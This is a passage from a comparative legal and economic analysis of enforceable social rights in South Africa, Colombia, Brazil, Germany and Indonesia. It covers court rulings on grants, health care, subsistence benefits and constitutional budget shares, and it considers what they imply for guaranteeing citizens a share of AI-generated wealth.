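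Twala blames the stricter criteria for the fall. According to his figures, officials approved about 69 per cent of applications in both months, so almost all of the fall came from people not applying, perhaps because they thought the new limit excluded them or because they could not manage the online form. The fall did not require a minister to announce a cut or parliament to vote for one.

In June 2022 the Black Sash, a human rights organisation, sued over the lower limit. The government settled and raised the limit to R624, then in line with the official food poverty line, the income below which a person cannot afford enough to eat. The limit has not changed since August 2022. The grant stayed at R350 until April 2024, when it rose to R370.

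The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, then challenged the rules as a whole. Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled for them on 23 January 2025. Much of his judgment is about how an eligible person could fail to get the money:

- Applicants had to apply online, although many had no smartphone or internet access. People claiming other grants could apply at an office.
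- Officials compared names with government databases that everyone agreed were out of date. A 2021 university study estimated that these checks wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people.
- Automated bank checks counted any deposit as income, even a one-off gift or money the applicant was holding for somebody else.
- Rejected applicants could not submit new evidence on appeal.
- Between 10 and 15 per cent of the people whom officials did approve went unpaid each month.

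Twala found that the government was using these obstacles to limit the number of recipients and therefore spending. The Treasury, which had joined the case, said they were ordinary safeguards against fraud in a scheme with millions of claimants. Twala accepted that such a scheme needs safeguards, and he allowed two disputed questions on the form because officials may ask applicants how they live. But he redefined income as money that people receive regularly from work, business or investments. The Treasury said that excluding other payments would cost up to R60 billion a year.

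The available-funds rule limited payments "to the amount appropriated for the 2024/2025 financial year". If the money ran out, approved claimants would get nothing. The government replied that this had never happened, but Twala thought that was because the other rules kept people away. The government accepted that more than 18.3 million people might qualify, and Twala saw no rational basis for budgeting for only 10.5 million. The budget appears too small even for that number, since the R33.6 billion set aside for 2024/25 would pay R370 a month to only about 7.6 million people.

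Twala relied on *Blue Moonlight*, a Constitutional Court case about emergency housing for people facing eviction in Johannesburg. The city had said that its budget contained no money for them. The Court held that this was no excuse if the city should have budgeted for it. Twala applied the same reasoning to the grant and struck down the rule. On this reading, "available resources" can include more than the amount in the budget, so a government cannot escape its duty by voting too little money. The Sanders bill would also make payments depend on what Congress appropriates each year, but no constitutional right backs it, so nobody could use this argument against Congress.

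The R350 grant was worth 56 per cent of the food poverty line of R624 in 2021. By 2023 the line had risen to R760, and the grant was worth 46 per cent of it. Even after a R20 increase to R370, the grant was worth less than half the line. The Treasury admitted that the grant and the income limit had lost value, but argued that it could not afford to restore them. Twala called this retrogression and found it unconstitutional, partly because the government had raised its other grants every year and could not explain why it treated this one differently. The government also had not explained where it got the money for the R20 increase after saying that it could not afford any increase.

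The judge did not name a better figure. He wrote that the court was not an expert in budgeting and that it was not for him to tell ministers what to do. He ordered the social development minister to produce a plan to make up the lost value and progressively raise both the grant and the limit. He allowed four months for this, though the government had asked for about two years. The plan had to give due consideration to inflation, the food poverty line and the need to include everyone living in poverty. Twala also declared the R370 amount and the R624 limit invalid. That is hard to reconcile with his restraint, because it rules out the government's figures without establishing which figures would be valid.

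His judgment complicates the claim that reasonableness review cannot deal with amounts. The court ruled against the grant's value as well as its exclusions, although it compared that value with the government's own poverty line and treatment of other grants, and did not set a standard itself.

### The appeal, and the price of losing

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Gilbert Marcus, for the Treasury, told the judges that the High Court had ignored the evidence on the public finances and had intruded on the government's power to decide how to spend money. He said the relief the claimants wanted would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, depending on how far the grant and the limit rose, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*.

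Those sums are large compared with the roughly R250 billion that the state was spending on all social grants, but they are for the most expensive way to comply. Jason Brickhill, for the claimants, pointed out that the R20 increase had cost about R2 billion a year for 8.5 million people, less than 1 per cent of the grants budget, and said that his clients wanted increases of about that size. He also argued that a government that needs to limit the number of recipients should change the eligibility rules openly instead of making it hard to apply.

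Both descriptions of the case are partly right. Twala told the minister to consider the need to include everyone living in poverty, but he did not order R139 billion of spending. Paying the existing R370 a month to all 18.3 million people who might qualify would cost about R81 billion a year. Paying them the 2023 food poverty line of R760 would cost about R167 billion, two thirds of the whole grants budget. If a court adopted a minimum core of income at that level, it would have to decide whether the state could find the money, the question judges have tried to avoid since Grootboom.

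Judge Pieter Meyer also asked the government why officials could not give in-person help to applicants "without the means to even buy a cellphone". Herman van Eeden, representing the social development department and the agency that pays the grants, replied that having people process claims for a system with about 15 million names would cause "administrative paralysis". According to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, the claimants said that the system's database error rate was 33 per cent and that 99 per cent of appeals failed. The court reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November 2026, when the grant was still R370 and about 8 million people were receiving it.

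Delay saves the government money. If 18.3 million people qualify and 8.5 million receive the grant, the Treasury saves about R43 billion a year on the other 9.8 million, even at the current rate. Twala ordered no back payments, so if the government finally loses, it will have to pay more in future but will keep what it saved. That is a weak deterrent under the test B > p × L. The incentive to delay exists even if officials sincerely believe that the country cannot afford more.

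The case has also delayed Basic Income Support, a permanent scheme that might replace the grant. The social development department first took a draft to Cabinet in November 2024, and Cabinet sent it back and asked for stronger links to employment. The department says the revised version is ready, but the Treasury "insisted" that it wait for the appeal ruling, as Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. Officials say they would have to revise the policy if the court rules against the regulations.

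The government has extended the existing grant until March 2028 and still funds it through yearly allocations. The new policy would need permanent funding in the national budget, and the Treasury doubts that the country can afford that in the long run. The department plans to submit the finished policy to Cabinet by the end of March 2027, unless the ruling forces it to make changes first.

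## Colombia and Brazil: courts that order payment to individuals

South African judges mostly review programmes and leave the amounts to ministers. Judges in Colombia and Brazil are much more willing to decide what an individual should get and to order someone to provide it. A Colombian patient whose insurer refuses an operation can get a court order for it within two weeks.

### The tutela

The patient gets that order through a tutela, a petition that the Colombian constitution of 1991 created for people whose fundamental rights are threatened. Anyone can bring one before almost any judge, without a lawyer or a fee, and the judge must rule within ten days. The order takes effect at once, even if the other side appeals, and anyone who disobeys it risks a fine or up to six months' detention for contempt.

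The constitution did not list health among the fundamental rights, so judges at first ordered treatment only where a refusal put the claimant's life or dignity at risk. Over time they interpreted that condition more broadly. A 1993 reform created a system of health insurers, known as EPS, which receive a fixed yearly sum for each member and must provide the treatments in a national benefit plan. People with enough income pay into a "contributory" scheme, and the state covers poorer people in a "subsidised" one. Because the yearly sum is fixed, an insurer saves money when it refuses a treatment in the plan.

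Restrepo-Zea and Palacios-Romaña (2025), in *Right to health in Colombia*, report that Colombians brought 674,612 health tutelas between 1999 and 2008. In 54.4 per cent of these suits, the claimant wanted care that the benefit plan covered and that the system was already paying insurers to provide.

The yearly number of health suits (tutelas) rose from 24,843 in 2000 to 142,957 in 2008 and 207,368 in 2019, according to the Colombian health ministry's *Informe de tutelas por vulneración del derecho a la salud* (2026). It fell during the pandemic and then climbed to 312,573 in 2025, a third of all tutelas that year. Some of the growth came from wider insurance, since membership more than doubled over the period. But suits per thousand members also rose, from about 1.1 to 5.8.

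In 2018 judges granted 82 per cent of health tutelas, according to the ombudsman's figures in Sur's *La tutela y el derecho a la salud 2018*. People filed 781,484 tutelas of all kinds between January and August 2026, 26.1 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, as Vanguardia's *Estas son las entidades que más tutelas reciben en Colombia en 2026* (2026) reports. Every tutela goes to the Constitutional Court, which chooses a few to review. Its president, Paola Andrea Meneses, estimated in August that clearing the Court's backlog would take until 2028, according to Semana's *La escandalosa cifra de tutelas que llegan a diario a la Corte* (2026).

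### From single claims to whole systems

In two of its best-known rulings, the Constitutional Court tried to address the cause of many petitions instead of answering them one at a time. In January 2004 it joined 108 petitions from about 1,150 families displaced by the armed conflict. Its ruling, T-025, declared an "unconstitutional state of affairs", the Court's term for a mass violation of rights caused by failures in many public bodies.

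The judges found that the law promised displaced people aid that the government's budgets did not fund. They ordered officials to calculate the cost of this aid and find the money by a fixed date. If officials could not find it, they could openly reduce the aid, but they had to guarantee a minimum within six months, including food, shelter, emergency health care and schooling for children. South Africa's judges had declined to set this kind of minimum in Grootboom.

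The Court also kept the case open. *Beyond the Courtroom* (2011), by the legal scholar César Rodríguez-Garavito, counts 14 public hearings and 84 follow-up decisions over the next six years. Ministers had to defend their figures before organisations of displaced people. Spending on displaced people rose severalfold, though Rodríguez-Garavito found more progress on schooling and health coverage than on housing and incomes. Twenty years after the ruling, the Court was still monitoring compliance.

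In July 2008 the Court did the same for health. Ruling T-760 decided 22 tutelas, 20 from patients and two from an insurer, and declared health a fundamental right in itself. Of its 35 orders, 16 applied to the whole system. Members of the subsidised scheme had a smaller benefit plan than contributors, and the Court told the government to merge the two plans, starting with children. It also required regular updates of the plan, a register of refused treatments, a public ranking of insurers and faster repayment of insurers for treatments outside the plan.

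The government merged the plans. Restrepo-Zea and Palacios-Romaña write that children had equal benefits from October 2009 and everyone else by July 2012, and that by 2021 the plan included 97 per cent of the medical procedures authorised in the country. Insurers received 56 per cent as much for a subsidised member as for a contributor in 2008, and 87 per cent as much by 2023. Over the same period, the sum for each subsidised member grew about 2.6 times after inflation. This is a large transfer towards poorer people, though the ruling was one of several causes.

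Better insurance did not always bring treatment. According to the same study, the share of people not getting care rose from 21.5 per cent in 2008 to 33.9 per cent in 2023. The share of them who blamed a lack of money fell from 23.4 to 4.9 per cent, which suggests that waiting lists, distance and refusals had become the bigger obstacles.

### Congress answers with fiscal sustainability

Court-ordered spending alarmed the finance ministry, and in 2011, at the government's urging, Congress amended the constitution to make fiscal sustainability a criterion that every branch of the state must respect. After a high court has ruled, a minister or the inspector general can now open a "fiscal impact" procedure, explain what the judgment would cost, and ask the court to modify or postpone its effects. The court must consider the request but decides whether to grant it.

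Congress could have gone further and tried to weaken the social rights themselves, because it can amend the Colombian constitution without a referendum by passing a change in two successive sessions. The amendment instead forbids any authority to invoke fiscal sustainability in order to undermine fundamental rights, which had included health since T-760. The Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in 2012, and a government that wanted to spend less on court-ordered care still had to persuade the judges who had ordered it.

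### Orders that the government did not carry out

A special chamber of the Court has supervised T-760 since 2009. In *Auto 2049 de 2025* (Corte Constitucional, 10 December 2025), the chamber reviewed all 16 general orders. By then it had closed or suspended supervision of only three. Those three required officials to abolish two grounds for refusing to repay insurers, to process a backlog of claims from before October 2008, and to give new members a charter of their rights. Each order called for a specific act that the judges could check, like supplying nevirapine in South Africa.

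The open-ended orders went much worse. The Court had been waiting since 2015 for a reliable register of refused treatments. Reported refusals of treatments that insurers must cover from the yearly sum rose by 151 per cent between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024. The Court gave its lowest grade, general non-compliance, to the orders that by then required the government to pay insurers enough to cover the plan.

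The Court credits earlier contempt proceedings with getting the government to pay insurers a supplementary budget it owed for 2022, so in December 2025 it opened new ones over the yearly sum per member. On 1 October 2026 the chamber found that the government of Gustavo Petro had breached three orders to recalculate the sum for 2026, according to Semana's *Gobierno Petro incumplió tres órdenes para recalcular la UPC de 2026* (2026). It did not punish the former health minister, Guillermo Alfonso Jaramillo, because it found no intent or negligence on his part, and he had already left office. In terms of the test B > p × L, the Court was certain to notice the breach, but the minister personally lost nothing.

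The next government inherited the dispute. The health ministry must report by 15 January 2027 on how it will set the 2027 sum, according to La República's *Corte Constitucional fijó condiciones para la definición de la UPC de 2027* (2026). In November the Court also asked the president to consider including measures to improve the supply of medicines in the next national development plan, according to Radio Santa Fe's *Corte Constitucional pide al presidente de la República incluir en el Plan* (2026). That request is much weaker than the fixed dates in T-025.

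Even patients who win their own cases may have to wait. Nueva EPS, the largest insurer, accounted for 38 per cent of the tutelas that insurers reported in 2025. In July 2026 the Supreme Court, which is separate from the Constitutional Court, set a 60-day deadline for a plan to address the insurer's failure to obey tutela rulings, starting with the patients at greatest risk (Vanguardia's *Corte Suprema pone plazo de 60 días para resolver crisis por tutelas* (2026)).

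### Brazil's medicine cases

Brazil's 1988 constitution calls health a right of all and a duty of the state. In the 1990s, patients with HIV began to sue for antiretroviral drugs and won. Judges later read the clause as entitling each patient to whatever a doctor had prescribed, including drugs that the public health service (SUS) did not list.

Brazil's federal audit court found in 2017 that federal spending on court-ordered health care had risen from about R$70 million in 2008 to R$1 billion in 2015. States and municipalities, which can also be sued for care, had costs of their own. Between 2010 and 2015, more than half of the health ministry's spending on court-ordered medicines went to three drugs, none of them on the SUS list. Health budgets did not automatically grow to cover these orders. The constitution sets a minimum for health spending, and for some years a spending cap also applied.

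The Supreme Federal Court (STF) took many years to set limits. One of its leading cases began with a patient who needed an expensive drug that was not on the SUS list. By the time the judges decided the case in 2020, the SUS had added the drug. They rejected the state's appeal but did not settle the general rule until September 2024. STF's *Súmula vinculante 61* (2024) made that rule binding on all courts.

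The starting point, as reproduced by TJRJ, the state court of Rio de Janeiro, is that a patient cannot normally obtain a medicine that is missing from the public lists. To get an exception, the patient must show:

- that the authorities refused the drug, and that their decision not to list it was unlawful, overdue or never requested;
- that no listed drug would do instead;
- that good clinical evidence, such as randomised trials, supports the treatment and that the patient cannot do without it;
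- that the patient cannot afford to buy it.

Judges must also consult technical advisers where available, and the STF bars them from relying solely on a report by the claimant's own doctor. A judge who grants the drug must notify the health authorities so that they can consider listing it for everyone.

In a second case the STF unanimously approved most terms of three agreements between the federal, state and municipal governments on who handles and pays for such claims. Claims for the most expensive unlisted drugs now go to federal courts. TJMG (2025), the state court of Minas Gerais, reminded its judges in July 2025 that listed medicines remain free to everyone, without proof of need. That September the STF set similar conditions for claims against private health insurers over treatments not on their regulator's list.

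The rules should stop some wasteful orders, and the duty to notify could help other patients when one wins a case. But requiring trial evidence may favour claimants who can afford a specialist and a good lawyer.

### Who wins

The American legal scholar David Landau argued in *The Reality of Social Rights Enforcement* (2012) that suits of this kind, in Colombia and elsewhere, mostly help the middle class. People who know their rights and can reach a judge get the orders, and politicians tolerate those orders because they leave the wider system unchanged. Landau thought structural rulings such as T-025 were more likely to reach the poor.

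Octavio Ferraz, a Brazilian legal scholar, went further in *Harming the Poor Through Social Rights Litigation* (2011). A health service has a limited budget, so paying for one patient's drug takes money from something else, perhaps a clinic in a poor district. If the people who sue are better off than those who use the clinic, each court order takes money from the poorer group. Ferraz pointed out that suits were concentrated in Brazil's richer states. Ana Luiza Chieffi and Rita Barata (2009) examined nearly 3,000 suits that residents of the city of São Paulo brought in 2006. Almost three quarters of the claimants lived in the areas with the least social vulnerability, and fewer than half had their prescription from a public doctor.

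João Biehl, Mariana Socal and Joseph Amon found a quite different pattern in 1,262 suits for medicines in the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul (*The Judicialization of Health and the Quest for State Accountability*, 2016). Most claimants were poor and elderly, lived outside the big cities and depended on lawyers provided by the state. Most of the medicines they wanted were already on official lists. Ferraz's objection is much weaker in such cases, because the claimants were claiming what the health service had already promised everyone.

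Both findings may be correct. The São Paulo study classified people by neighbourhood, so a poor tenant in a well-off district counted as well-off. Access to lawyers probably explains more of the difference. São Paulo state set up its public defender's office only in 2006, the year of the sample, while Rio Grande do Sul had had one since the 1990s. If free lawyers explain the difference, the bias that Ferraz describes comes at least partly from the cost of suing, which a government can reduce.

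Filing a tutela is free and requires no lawyer, so Colombia is a good place to test whether poorer people sue as often as better-off people. The Ministerio de Salud y Protección Social collected data on 228,362 people who sued over health in 2025. Of these, 44 per cent belonged to the two poorest of the four groups in the government's register of households, and 8 per cent to the group that is neither poor nor vulnerable. Another 31 per cent were not in the register, and some of them were probably better off, since people mostly join it to qualify for social support. People who contribute to their health insurance made up 53 per cent of claimants. Based on 2023 membership, about 5 in every thousand contributors sued, compared with about 4 in every thousand members with subsidised insurance. In 2024 the two rates were almost equal.

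These figures show that some of the poorest Colombians hardly use the tutela, but they do not fit the claim that it is a middle-class privilege. Insurers reported 4.64 suits per thousand members in 2025, but Anas Wayuu and Dusakawi, two insurers that mainly serve indigenous communities, reported about 0.1. Chocó and La Guajira, two of the poorest departments, had fewer than 1.5 suits per thousand inhabitants, compared with 13.6 in Risaralda, in the richer coffee-growing region. Good care does not explain the low rate in Chocó, where the Constitutional Court has spent years supervising a failing public hospital.

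People who do not sue can also lose when others do. In the Colombian newspaper column *Tutela en salud*, Morales Sánchez (2026) complains that patients use tutelas to shorten their wait while the resources for treating them fail to keep pace. If a surgeon can do only ten operations a week, a court order to treat an eleventh patient delays someone else's operation.

Insurers gain from this too. Suppose an insurer refuses a treatment costing 1 million pesos to 100 members who are entitled to it. If ten of them sue and eight win, the insurer pays 8 million pesos and keeps 92 million. Although claimants win 80 per cent of their cases, the insurer pays for only 8 per cent of its refusals. Contempt proceedings can make it obey the eight orders but do not help the other 92 patients. A government that owed every citizen a share of AI wealth could save money in the same way, by paying only those who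 sued.

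## Germany: a guaranteed minimum that cannot be amended away

When Germany's highest court finds the basic welfare benefit unconstitutional, parliament has to change the law for every recipient, so the government cannot save money by paying only the people who sue, as Colombian insurers can. Germany is also much richer than the countries in the last two sections, and its guarantee is harder to repeal because no majority in parliament, however large, may abolish the principles behind it.

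### What two thirds of parliament may not change

Amending the Basic Law, Germany's 1949 constitution, normally takes two thirds of the votes in both the Bundestag, the elected house, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states. Article 79(3), often called the eternity clause, forbids amendments that affect the country's division into states or the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20, whatever the majority. Article 1 declares human dignity inviolable and obliges the state to protect it. Article 20 makes Germany a "democratic and social federal state".

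Neither article mentions welfare payments. The drafters were thinking of the Nazi state's denial of basic rights, and Bittner (2011) notes in *Human Dignity as a Matter of Legislative Consistency in an Ideal World* that they did not envisage a constitutional right to state benefits. The Federal Constitutional Court developed that right decades later by reading the two articles together. Article 1 creates the claim, because people cannot live in dignity without the means to live, and Article 20 requires parliament to meet it.

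The eternity clause protects principles but not every detail that follows from them. The Court has reviewed amendments on telephone tapping (1970) and the bugging of homes (2004) under the clause and upheld both, and it has never struck an amendment down. Brazil's constitution has a similar clause protecting individual rights, though lawyers disagree about whether it covers social rights such as health. Germany's right to a minimum income rests on the judges' reading of two short articles, so later judges could narrow it without an amendment. A new constitution could also replace the Basic Law, including the eternity clause.

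### Hartz IV: the judges check the sums

In January 2005 Germany merged two older benefits into one, known as Hartz IV after Peter Hartz, who chaired the commission behind the reform. A single adult in the western states received €345 a month for food, clothing and other everyday needs. The state paid rent, heating and health insurance separately. Two lower courts doubted that the amounts were constitutional and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

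The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 9 February 2010* (2010) recognised a right to whatever a person needs for physical existence and for "a minimum of participation in social, cultural and political life". The judges attached no condition like the one in South Africa's constitution, which limits social rights to what the state can do "within its available resources". They also held that parliament must write the claim into a statute. A budget line is not enough, because nobody can sue on a budget, and voluntary help from the state or charities is not enough either. The Sanders bill would fail that requirement because it would only authorise Congress to vote the money each year.

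The Basic Law sets no amount, so the Court asks whether the benefit is "evidently insufficient", which is a very low bar for the government to clear. It then asks whether parliament calculated the amount openly, from reliable figures and by a plausible method.

The method in 2005 began with a survey, held every five years, in which about 60,000 households recorded their income and spending. Officials took the single-person households, removed those living mainly on social assistance, and looked at what the poorest fifth of the rest spent. They counted some kinds of spending in full, some in part and some not at all, and then adjusted the total for the years since the survey. In symbols,

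$$R = u\sum_i a_i c_i$$

where R is the monthly rate, cᵢ is the group's average spending on item i, aᵢ is the fraction that officials counted, and u is the adjustment for later years.

The judges accepted the method but found that the government had not followed it. Officials had cut the clothing figure to exclude furs and tailor-made suits, and the leisure figure to exclude sports boats and gliders, without knowing whether poor households bought any of these things. They had left out education and gave no reason. They had set u equal to the yearly change in state pensions, which depends on wages and the finances of the pension system. The Court objected that wage growth does not measure what a person needs to live on.

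Children under 14 received 60 per cent of the adult rate, or €207. Nobody had investigated their needs, and the judges pointed out that children "are not small adults". A school pupil, for example, needs exercise books and a calculator.

Yet the Court did not find €345, or even the €207, evidently insufficient, so it refused to order any increase. It gave parliament until 31 December 2010 to calculate the rates properly and left the old ones in force until then, because without them officials would have had no legal basis for paying anybody. From the day of the judgment, however, recipients with an unusual recurring need that the flat rate could not cover could claim extra money.

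### A rise of five euros

The rate for a single adult was €359 when the Court ruled. Parliament missed the deadline by a few weeks, but the Court had ordered that any late law must apply from 1 January 2011. The new rate was €364.

One of Europe's best-known social rights judgments led to an increase of only €5 a month, or 1.4 per cent. About 6.7 million people were receiving Hartz IV, according to ESCR-Net's *Hartz IV GFCC, Judgment of the First Senate of 09 February 2010*, so the increase cost at most about €400 million a year. The government had kept it small by changing the calculation. It based the benefit on the spending of the poorest 15 per cent of single households instead of the poorest 20, and stopped counting alcohol and tobacco. Children gained more, mostly through a separate package that helped pay for school supplies, trips, lunches and club fees.

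Nobody received back payments for 2005 to 2010. The Court reasoned that the law had been unclear, that repayment would disrupt the budget, and that the old benefits had not been evidently too low. In the test B > p × L, a government that miscalculates the benefit is quite likely to lose in court eventually, so p is high, but the loss, L, may be little more than having to recalculate the benefit.

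Claimants also challenged the new calculation, but the Court upheld it in 2014. According to ESCR-Net's summary, the judges held that courts should intervene only where parliament's approach is clearly defective. They warned parliament not to wait for the next routine adjustment if prices suddenly soared. Bertram (2026) reports in *Bundessozialgericht* that the Federal Social Court, the top court for benefit claims, has also found the later rate of €446 constitutional. But that court held that officials may not issue blanket rejections of claims for additional needs, which is the part of the 2010 judgment that still gives individuals grounds to sue.

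### Asylum seekers: a sum that was plainly too low

Asylum seekers received a separate, lower benefit. A 1993 law set it at about €225 a month for an adult and told ministers to review the amounts every year. By 2012 they had still not raised them, although the cost of living had risen by at least 30 per cent, according to ESCR-Net's *Judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court in the proceeding 1 BvL 10/10*.

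In July 2012 the Court found the payments to asylum seekers evidently insufficient, a finding it had refused to make about Hartz IV. As with Hartz IV, the government could not show how it had calculated the figures, which dated from 1993. The judges rejected the argument that low payments might discourage people from coming to Germany, because dignity does not depend on immigration status.

This time the Court ordered an interim rate instead of leaving the old sums in place while parliament worked on new ones. The rate was about €336 a month for a single adult, at 2011 prices, and the Court backdated it to January 2011 for anyone whose claim was still open. It took the figure from the calculation parliament had made for other benefit recipients. Parliament's replacement did not take effect until March 2015, and the interim rate protected asylum seekers from the delay. In South Africa's grant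 case, by contrast, the government keeps whatever it saves while the appeal continues.

The two benefits still differ. For 2026 the government planned to pay a single asylum seeker €455 a month and other recipients €563, according to osna.fm's *Basic Income*. Asylum seekers' payments fell by €19 in 2025 because they lacked the legal protection against reductions that other recipients had.

### Sanctions: how far the minimum can fall

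Hartz IV recipients had to look for work and accept reasonable offers. Job centres cut the standard rate by 30 per cent for three months after a first breach of these duties, and by 60 per cent after a second within a year. After a third breach, they stopped the whole benefit, including rent and health insurance.

A trained warehouse clerk from Erfurt turned down a warehouse job in 2014 because he wanted to work in sales, and then did not use a voucher for a trial in a sales job. He lost €234.60 a month in benefits, according to Naharnet's *German Court Slaps Down Harshest Sanctions against Jobseekers* (2019). The Constitutional Court ruled on his case in 2019.

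In *Sanctions imposed on recipients of unemployment benefits to enforce their cooperation obligations* (2019), the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state can sometimes cut even the guaranteed minimum. The state only owes support to people who cannot support themselves, so it may require them to help end their own need. But a sanction takes away money that a person needs for a dignified life, so the judges wanted proof that it worked. They accepted a 30 per cent cut as plausible, provided that job centres could waive it in cases of extreme hardship and would end it once the person cooperated. The Court stopped the 60 per cent and total cuts because nobody had produced good evidence that they worked.

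The limit is less firm than it sounds. The judges wrote that better evidence might justify harsher cuts, and that the state could withdraw all benefits from someone who refuses a real and reasonable job that pays enough to live on. According to a Bundestag briefing, they also set no deadline for new rules. Officials did not have to repay people who had let an earlier sanction become final.

### The reform of 2026

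Hartz IV became Bürgergeld ("citizen's income") in 2023. The coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats that took office in 2025 replaced it with a stricter benefit called Grundsicherung ("basic security"). The Bundestag passed the reform on 5 March 2026 by 321 votes to 268, according to *German Bundestag approves tough Burgergeld reform* (2026), and the new rules began to apply on 1 July. They affect about 5.5 million people.

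A breach of duty now generally cuts a recipient's standard rate by 30 per cent for three months, from €563 to about €394. Under the reform, job centres can withdraw the whole standard rate the first time someone refuses a specific job offer, according to Sanktionsfrei (2026), a group that campaigns against sanctions. A 2024 rule allowed this only after an earlier sanction. Job centres can also treat a recipient who keeps missing appointments as unreachable and stop the benefit completely.

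Sanktionsfrei thinks these rules are very probably unconstitutional. The case against the first rule seems weaker, because the 2019 judgment allowed total withdrawal of benefits from people who refuse a suitable job, but only if the job is actually available and pays enough to live on. Missed appointments do not fit that exception. Sanktionsfrei argues that by calling people unreachable, the government is avoiding the sections of the law on which the Court ruled.

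The government justified the reform partly as a way to save money. In *Neue Grundsicherung*, Jürgen Schupp of the research institute DIW expects small savings at best, since many recipients face serious obstacles to finding work. If he is right, the government gained little money by testing the limits of the 2019 ruling, and the benefit was mostly political.

On the day the rules took effect, Ines Schwerdtner, a leader of the Left Party, said the party was considering a constitutional challenge, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schwerdtner* (2026). The party cannot bring one alone, because review at parliament's request needs a quarter of the Bundestag's 630 members, or 158, and the Left and the Greens together won only 149 seats in 2025. A state government could also request review. Alternatively, a judge could refer a recipient's case, as happened with the earlier rulings, though the clerk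 from Erfurt waited five years for a decision.

The government has also held down the amount. The standard rate rose from €502 to €563 in January 2024, after a burst of inflation, and has stayed there. The yearly formula would have produced lower sums for 2026, according to the federal law gazette, Bundesgesetzblatt (2025), but a protective clause in the statute kept the old ones. In November 2026 the Bundestag voted to keep the rate at €563 until the middle of 2028 (Klose 2026, *Grundsicherung*). If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, €563 will then buy what about €515 bought at the start of 2024.

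A freeze of four and a half years is far shorter than the nineteen-year freeze on asylum seekers' benefits, and the large rise in 2024 makes it easier to defend. *Weniger Grundsicherungsgeld 2027?* (Piekarz, 2026) reports that new calculations had even pointed to lower rates for 2027. Still, the 2010 judgment requires parliament to respond promptly when prices rise, and a long freeze makes that harder.

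### A floor, not a share

The formula R = uΣaᵢcᵢ does not include national income, which affects the benefit only if it changes what poorer households spend. A single adult receives €563 a month, or €6,756 a year, which is about 13.5 per cent of Germany's output per person if that is roughly €50,000. If AI tripled output per person to €150,000, with the gains going to the owners of AI companies, and prices and poorer households' spending stayed the same, the benefit would still be €6,756. That would be 4.5 per cent of output per person, and the government would have met its duty in full.

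Some growth reaches recipients. From 2011 the yearly adjustment gave prices a weight of 70 per cent and net wages 30 per cent, so a 10 per cent rise in net wages with stable prices would raise the benefit by 3 per cent. But parliament chose that link to wages, and the benefit would rise little if AI raised profits instead. The government now wants to change the formula and expects this to save €78 million, according to Bertram (2026) in *Grundsicherung*.

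The minimum could even shrink if AI made poorer workers poorer, because the rate is calculated from their spending, cᵢ. The Court limited this risk by requiring officials to leave households with incomes below the benefit level out of the calculation. Parliament's protective clause also helps, but parliament can repeal it.

Recipients would have one argument for a higher minimum. The judges said that the minimum must suit a society's stage of development, and that people need different things in "a technological information society" than they did before. If people could not find a job, see a doctor or deal with the authorities without an AI system, the minimum would probably have to cover one. That claim would still be based on need, so it would not entitle anybody to a share of the profits of the company that made the system.

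A guaranteed minimum has an advantage over a share of AI wealth because it does not fall when share prices do. Germany could try to guarantee both by adding a citizens' share of AI wealth to the Basic Law. But Article 79(3) protects the principles of Articles 1 and 20 from amendment, and it would not protect a new article on AI wealth. The same two-thirds majority in each chamber that is needed to add the article could later remove it.

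## Budget shares and cash transfers written into constitutions

Germany's guaranteed minimum depends on what poorer households spend, so AI could make the country far richer without raising the minimum. A constitution can avoid this problem by guaranteeing a percentage of public money. Indonesia reserves a fifth of the state budget for education, Brazil reserves shares of its revenue for education and health, and Kenya reserves 0.5 per cent of national revenue for neglected areas. Mexico's constitution instead forbids inflation-adjusted cuts to spending on old-age pensions and other cash transfers.

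A number looks hard to evade, because anyone can check whether the government has paid it. The rule is

$$E \geq s \times R$$

where E is spending on the protected purpose, R is the revenue or budget from which the government works out the share, and s is the share itself. But a government that wants to spend less can leave s alone and count other spending as part of E, or take money out of R before it does the sum. It can also pay late, amend the constitution, or simply not pay.

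### Indonesia: a fifth of the budget for schools

Since 2002, Article 31(4) of Indonesia's constitution has required the state to prioritise education by giving it at least 20 per cent of the national budget and of regional budgets. Earlier promises of money for education were made in ordinary laws and decrees, which legislators could change whenever they liked and nobody could challenge in court, as Omara (2016) explains in *The Constitutionalization of Budget for Education and Its Judicial Enforcement in Indonesia*. The Indonesian constitutional lawyer Denny Indrayana called the new clause largely symbolic because it sets no penalty. Omara disagrees, because Indonesia passes its yearly budget as a law, and the Constitutional Court, which opened in 2003, can review laws.

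Teachers and education activists soon challenged an official note to the education law that allowed the government to reach 20 per cent in stages. In 2005 the Court struck the note down, reasoning that the constitution expressly set the figure and an ordinary law could not weaken it. Three judges dissented, pointing out that the clause does not say how quickly the state must reach 20 per cent.

The 2005 budget gave education only about 6 per cent. The Court found that this violated the constitution but left the budget in force. Striking it down would have forced the government to use the previous year's budget, which gave education even less. The 2007 budget gave education 11.8 per cent. The Court ruled this unconstitutional too, and warned that next time it might void the entire budget.

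In February 2008 the Court made the 20 per cent target easier to reach by ruling that it should include teachers' salaries, which the education law had excluded. A teacher and a lecturer had brought the case. The majority added that the government would then have no reason to delay meeting the target any longer. The three dissenters objected that the ruling would leave less money for everything else in education, and that the Court had earlier left the question to legislators. *Court rapped over ruling on education budget* (Maulia, 2008) reports that a coalition of education watchdogs also criticised the ruling because it would let the government meet the target without spending more.

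The definition's effect on the reported total became clear that August. Press reports had put education spending for 2008 at around Rp44 trillion, but President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono told parliament it was Rp154.2 trillion. *House members warn public about 'tricky' leap in education budget* (Maulia and Nurhayati, 2008) quotes a lawmaker who suspected that the larger figure included salaries and the training programmes of other state institutions.

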